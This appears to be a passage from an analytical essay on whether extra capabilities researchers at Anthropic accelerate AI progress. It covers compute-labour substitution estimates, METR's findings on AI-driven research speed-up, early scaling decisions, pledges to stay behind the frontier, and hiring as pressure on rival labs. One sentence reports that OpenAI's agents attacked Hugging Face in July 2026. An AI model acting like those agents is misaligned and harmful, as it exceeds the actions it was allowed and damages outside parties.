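The table shows how much a 2% increase in researchers adds to effort. In the middle column, people and computing power are in balance. In the last column, each researcher has a quarter as much computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | In balance | A quarter of the computing power per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neither can replace the other) | 0% | 0% |
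| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.58 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If labs can easily replace people with chips, they should have responded by using far more computing power per employee, and they did. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with about 2.58% more computing power per employee, so their estimate of σ is 2.58.

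But models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the biggest model. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing a lab's raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. So if computing power is scarce, 200 extra researchers add more than the simple formula predicts under the first estimate, and nothing under the second.

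The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and the headcounts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

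Nick Joseph, who ran Anthropic's model training and was trying to hire researchers, said in 2024 that the main limits on AI progress were people and time rather than data or computing power. If he was right, extra researchers contributed more to progress at that time than the simple formula suggests.

Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a parameter, so that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The three-day estimate already includes some of this duplication, because it is based on what past increases in effort achieved.

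### When AI systems do the research

METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of test scores. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. A hiring spree may have helped start the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

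Extra researchers can still be useful when AI agents do much of the work. Suppose a researcher spends four days of each project writing code and running experiments, and one day deciding what to try. If agents cut the four days to half a day, she finishes a project in a day and a half, and each extra researcher adds more than three times as many projects as before. Everyone else has agents too, though, so 2% more researchers still add at most 2% to the total number of projects. If agents learn to choose the projects as well, a lab could run thousands of copies, and one more person would add almost nothing.

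Labs seem to be somewhere in the middle. At OpenAI, agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run finished models. Overall, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

Agents also use a lot of computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026 at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. A lab with no computing power to spare can't give any to a new researcher without taking it from her colleagues, so the pessimistic rows of the table are more relevant than they were in 2021.

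Better AI models also help researchers build better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without any extra people or chips if a one-point rise in a standard capability index made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at roughly 9%, three-fifths of that threshold. A 1% gain in efficiency would then lead to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. But if efficiency is also growing twice as fast, as METR's finding might suggest, a 2.5% gain is worth about four days, hardly more than before.

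Above the threshold, the series would grow without limit, and a small early push could have an enormous effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, though their estimate is rough. The claim that 200 people make only a few days' difference is therefore much more reliable for the years before 2026 than after.

### Did careful people start the race?

The critics' strongest evidence concerns a handful of people at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably as their size, data and computing power increase.

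According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, although some colleagues preferred to move gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay releasing them to allow time to make them safe. GPT-3 then led researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to press their managers for more computing power.

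One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, hundreds of times the three-day speedup estimated for 200 average researchers. The critic gives no calculation, but the guess concerns people who chose what a whole field would work on, and a formula based on headcount can't capture that influence.

Defenders usually reply that someone else would have done the work. Anthropic noted in a 2023 statement of its views that the computing power used for the largest models had already been growing tenfold a year. Critics answer that Google, which invented the transformer, declined to scale up language models until ChatGPT alarmed its executives, and that Chinese investors also waited for proof that the approach would pay.

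The critics have the stronger argument about timing. Rivals' executives acted late, and because of what OpenAI had shown them. It is less clear that the mission was responsible, since OpenAI also had colleagues such as Ilya Sutskever who supported the same plan. The episode is also hard to repeat, because every large technology company now believes in scaling and a worried researcher who joins Anthropic in 2026 can't persuade them of it.

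### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The company was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to "kick off a race". This is good evidence that in 2022 it was willing to give up a commercial lead.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talks with Amodei that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but would not be the first to release them. At least one other investor reportedly had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Some employees have said that staying behind the frontier was a priority for a time but never a commitment. Even if they are right, a researcher who joined in 2022 expecting Anthropic to stay behind ended up doing work she hadn't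 agreed to.

The same complaint returned when METR published its findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei had called on the industry to slow down while METR was still doing its research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that outsiders need to know how fast AI is progressing, which was why Anthropic had invited METR in. He said the company had withheld details of what was driving the speed-up partly because they could help others go faster.

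In September Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only step Anthropic had promised to take alone was to let independent evaluators work inside the company, while slowing down depended on other companies and governments. But on 30 November, in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is far longer than the few days that 200 extra researchers might save, but the frontier will be delayed by that much only if the other leading labs wait too.

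### Does Anthropic make the race respectable?

Critics also say that Anthropic makes frontier AI work look respectable. Well-known figures in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply there, and sympathetic billionaires invested. Someone with doubts about the industry might decide the work was acceptable after seeing people with the same doubts join it. This could increase the number of people working at every lab, and Anthropic's hiring records would not include those who went elsewhere. Nobody has measured the effect, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of high pay and exciting work.

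Respectability may also affect regulation. Critics accuse Anthropic of using its reputation to weaken bills in California and New York while claiming to support strong oversight. Nathan Calvin, who criticised a draft bill the company had shared with Congress, has other complaints, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its dropped pledge to pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with his own list, which included support for a California safety law, strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of Mythos, the dispute with the US military, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but suspects it had little alternative in several cases.

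Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up revenue for safety and still speed up AI progress. A recruit has to decide which matters more.

### Would the frontier advance anyway?

The main defence of doing capabilities work at a safety lab is that the alternative is worse. Joseph argued in 2024 that if worried people called for a pause, only the most careful companies would stop, leaving the least careful in the lead. He thought a pause might eventually be right, but only after tests had shown that models were catastrophically dangerous and that attempts to make them safe had failed.

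One objection is that every lab can say this about the others, so the argument never gives any lab a reason to stop. Anthropic tried to answer this in its 2023 statement by saying it would act as if making AI safe might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary, and would sound the alarm if it proved nearly impossible. Critics reply that the company has never said what evidence would make it stop, and that in July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would be unable to control the technology. He has since become much more worried. In his September essay he called for slower progress and admitted that Anthropic understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models. So he can change his mind, but there is still no published test that would oblige him to stop.

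Another defence is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. This is a good reason for them to work closely with a frontier lab, but a weaker reason for the lab to recruit more capabilities researchers. METR, for example, examined three unreleased Anthropic models without building any itself. After the leading labs signed a White House agreement on AI safety, Anthropic reportedly said that "you can't do safety from second place". But much of its own early safety research used models that it believed were behind the best of the time or that it had decided not to release.

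Defenders who say the frontier would advance just as fast without Anthropic can't consistently claim that its mission added many useful researchers to the field. They can still say that it moves researchers from careless labs to a careful one, which makes most of those researchers displaced hires. In that case, any harm Anthropic has done came mostly from its products, its example and the money it attracted.

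Joseph advised people considering capabilities jobs to ask staff how their work leads to a better outcome, then check the answer with safety researchers inside and outside the company. He also told them to look at the company's record and governance, and to ask whether it would still be following the same plan in five years. The advice is sensible, but an applicant in 2022 would have found little record to examine, and one in 2024 would have read a scaling policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

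### Hiring as pressure on rivals

Amodei also expects rivals to copy a responsible lab's practices so that they stop losing recruits, as does Holden Karnofsky. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and the argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic adds anyone to the field.

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports how Anthropic's CEO tries to bring this about. In 2024 he said he told recruits to write to the company they had rejected and list their reasons for choosing Anthropic. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said, and soon it has a team doing the same thing. In his essay of November 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, many of them because of some responsible practice. He said that once a few recruits had told the companies they turned down,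 those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

A lab's safety mission can put pressure on rivals only by attracting people who had offers from them, and most of those people would have worked in AI anyway. A physicist who would never have applied to OpenAI has no offer from it to turn down. A mission could therefore make the industry safer without adding anyone to the workforce, but it would put no pressure on rivals if it attracted only people new to the field.

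Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea of the letters but doubts that the reasons they give are always sincere. Candidates want to fit in at Anthropic, so they may credit the practice even if they came for other reasons, and the rival then overestimates the practice's importance. He thinks the results are usually good. But rivals may stop taking the letters seriously if they realise that new hires write them because the chief executive asked.

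In the passage about recruits, Amodei names neither a practice nor a company that copied it. Three changes at rival labs are possible examples.

The first is the spread of scaling policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by mid-2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own. Rivals clearly adopted the form, but METR had helped develop the idea and probably put pressure on all three companies, so lost recruits may have had nothing to do with it. Calvin complains that Anthropic was also the first company to add a separate, weaker set of rules to satisfy the law. If rivals copy that too, the race will be toward weaker rules.

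The second is independent evaluators working inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment within days, which is too soon for recruits to have been the cause. Amodei had made the proposal publicly, so OpenAI would have looked bad if it had refused. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, later described OpenAI as allowing "at least some form" of the arrangement. He also thinks neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised. If he is right, OpenAI has so far copied Anthropic's wording more fully than the original proposal, which Anthropic hasn't fully carried out either.

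The third is OpenAI's increased safety work. The company says that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, because of new hires and because existing researchers changed topics. This is a real change in practice, but OpenAI says the growth picked up after July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That embarrassing failure explains the timing better than rejected job offers do.

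No rival seems to have said publicly that losing recruits made it change a safety practice. Rivals would have little reason to admit this, so Amodei's account may still be partly true. Applicants can see a published policy or a famous safety team, but they can't easily check a company's security or how it makes decisions under pressure. A rival that only wants its recruits back therefore has more reason to copy the things applicants can see.

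Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic can influence its rivals' practices only while it competes with them, and competing also encourages them to build more powerful models faster. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks the practices Anthropic is spreading are far from adequate. Someone who thinks those practices would prevent a catastrophe could approve of the same trade.

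### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about factual questions that nobody can answer yet: how far people can replace computing power, whether Google would have scaled up language models without OpenAI's example, and why rivals adopted scaling policies. Records of the rivals' internal discussions would settle the last question. For the first, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which labs randomly vary the labour and computing power each team gets, or a cheaper survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips.

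Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about taking the job. Suppose both believe that one more capabilities researcher at Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by a few minutes, and that having a careful lab at the frontier makes catastrophe slightly less likely. One takes the job because she expects the outcome to be better. The other refuses because he thinks it is wrong to help build something that could kill people who never agreed to the risk, even if others might build it anyway. Better estimates of the refill rate or of σ wouldn't change his mind.

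Amodei's position combines the two kinds of claim. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The feasibility of a pause depends on what other companies and governments would do, while its desirability depends partly on whether AI can be built safely, which is also a factual question, and partly on how much danger he would accept for the benefits he expects. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone relevant, including China, joined it. If he would want one, his disagreement with many of his critics would be mainly about what other countries would do. Otherwise, they would also disagree about how safely AI can be built and how much risk its benefits justify.
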